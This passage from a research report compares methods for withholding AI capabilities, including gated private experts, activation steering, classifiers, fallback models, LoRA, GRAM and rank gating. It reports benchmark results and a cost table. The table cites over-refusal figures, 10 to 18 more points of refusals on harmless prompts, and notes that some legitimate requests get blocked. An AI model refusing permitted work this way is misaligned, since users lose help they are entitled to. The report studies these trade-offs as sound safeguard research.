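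The sealed test was harder and less like the training data. It used CCTU, a benchmark that requires the model to complete tool-use tasks under explicit constraints, sometimes over several rounds. Huang and Singh fixed every detail of the test in advance. The Qwen model completed 24 of the 160 tasks (15.0%) without the private experts and 23 (14.4%) with them.

The private experts did better on three tasks and the public model on four. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 3.75 points to a gain of 2.5. A gain as large as the one on ToolFailBench would fall far outside it, so the training evidently didn't improve tool use in general. The tests ran without errors, so a broken program doesn't explain the failure. Huang and Singh list several possible causes, such as a poor match between the training data and the test, but no one can tell from their experiments which one is responsible.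 A provider that sells access to a specialist module should therefore test it on the customers' actual work.

### What a gain under allow leaves out

All these scores measure what the private experts add for authorized users, not the performance lost by withholding tool use. Other users keep the unchanged public model, which can do about half of the ToolFailBench tasks. To remove that ability too, the provider would have to change the public model, which could damage other skills, as Jin and colleagues' cleanup did. Huang and Singh did not measure such damage because they never tried to remove an ability.

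They also did not measure how well the model handles authorized users' ordinary requests, such as a letter for the laboratory, which the private experts must help process while the gate is open. The 25 tasks without tools suggest no great harm, but they are too few and too similar to the other tasks to show how well the model writes letters or solves mathematics problems. A provider could avoid the problem by opening the gate only for requests that need the restricted capability, but it would need a way to recognise them.

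### Comparing the four costs

The table compares each method's effect on task performance. GRAM's two figures are compute ratios from the 800-million-parameter models, where 1 means equal to ordinary training. The rank-gating row uses the chemistry profile's losses on unseen questions.

| Method | Legitimate requests blocked | General performance | Permitted capability | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
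| Activation steering | 10 to 18 points more refusals on harmless test prompts | Little change in knowledge and mathematics, some loss in programming and tool use | No separate measurement | Almost none |
| Probe and classifier on Sonnet 4.5 | At most 0.05% of traffic | Unchanged for requests that pass | Unchanged for requests that pass | Probably under 1% of the model's own |
| Fable 5.1 with fallback | Some harmless requests, plus dual-use work blocked on purpose | 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Vetted users can apply for Mythos | A second model answers flagged requests |
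| Private experts | None blocked, but unverified professionals get the public model | Unchanged when denied, barely tested when allowed | +21.3, +5.0 and −0.6 points on three tool tests | 151 million parameters, 16 million training tokens |
| Matched LoRA | As for private experts | Unchanged if the adapter is fully off | +20.0 and −1.0 points on two tool tests | About the same training as private experts |
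| GRAM | As for private experts | Core ratio 0.96 | Retained ratio 0.97 | One pretraining run, 197 million parameters in modules |
| Rank gating | None blocked, but answers get worse | 2.9 points lower on unrelated subjects | 2.3 points lower on related subjects | Training at several ranks and a search for each subject |

These rows cannot be ranked on one scale because even figures in the same column measure different things. The 0.05% is a share of all customer queries, while the 10 to 18 points come from prompts researchers chose for difficulty. GRAM's 0.97 is a share of training steps, not of correct answers.

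The studies also use different baselines. Huang and Singh added a skill to a finished model and measured the improvement, so their figures are mostly positive. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with a model that had learned everything, so any imperfection appears as a loss. The same module could therefore show a gain in the first comparison and a loss in the second.

The methods also withhold very different amounts of capability. The chemistry profile lowered scores by about three points in unrelated subjects and by only about five in chemistry, so it lost a lot of performance for little restriction. A gate in front of an empty module would cause none of the four kinds of performance loss, but it would also withhold no capability.

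A fair comparison would apply every method to the same model and the same restricted subject. Researchers would adjust each method until users without access scored equally badly on that subject, even after a serious attempt to elicit the knowledge, and then measure the four losses in task performance. Roland and colleagues came closest by comparing GRAM, LoRA, data filtering and unlearning on the same subjects, but they left out trained refusals and request filters.
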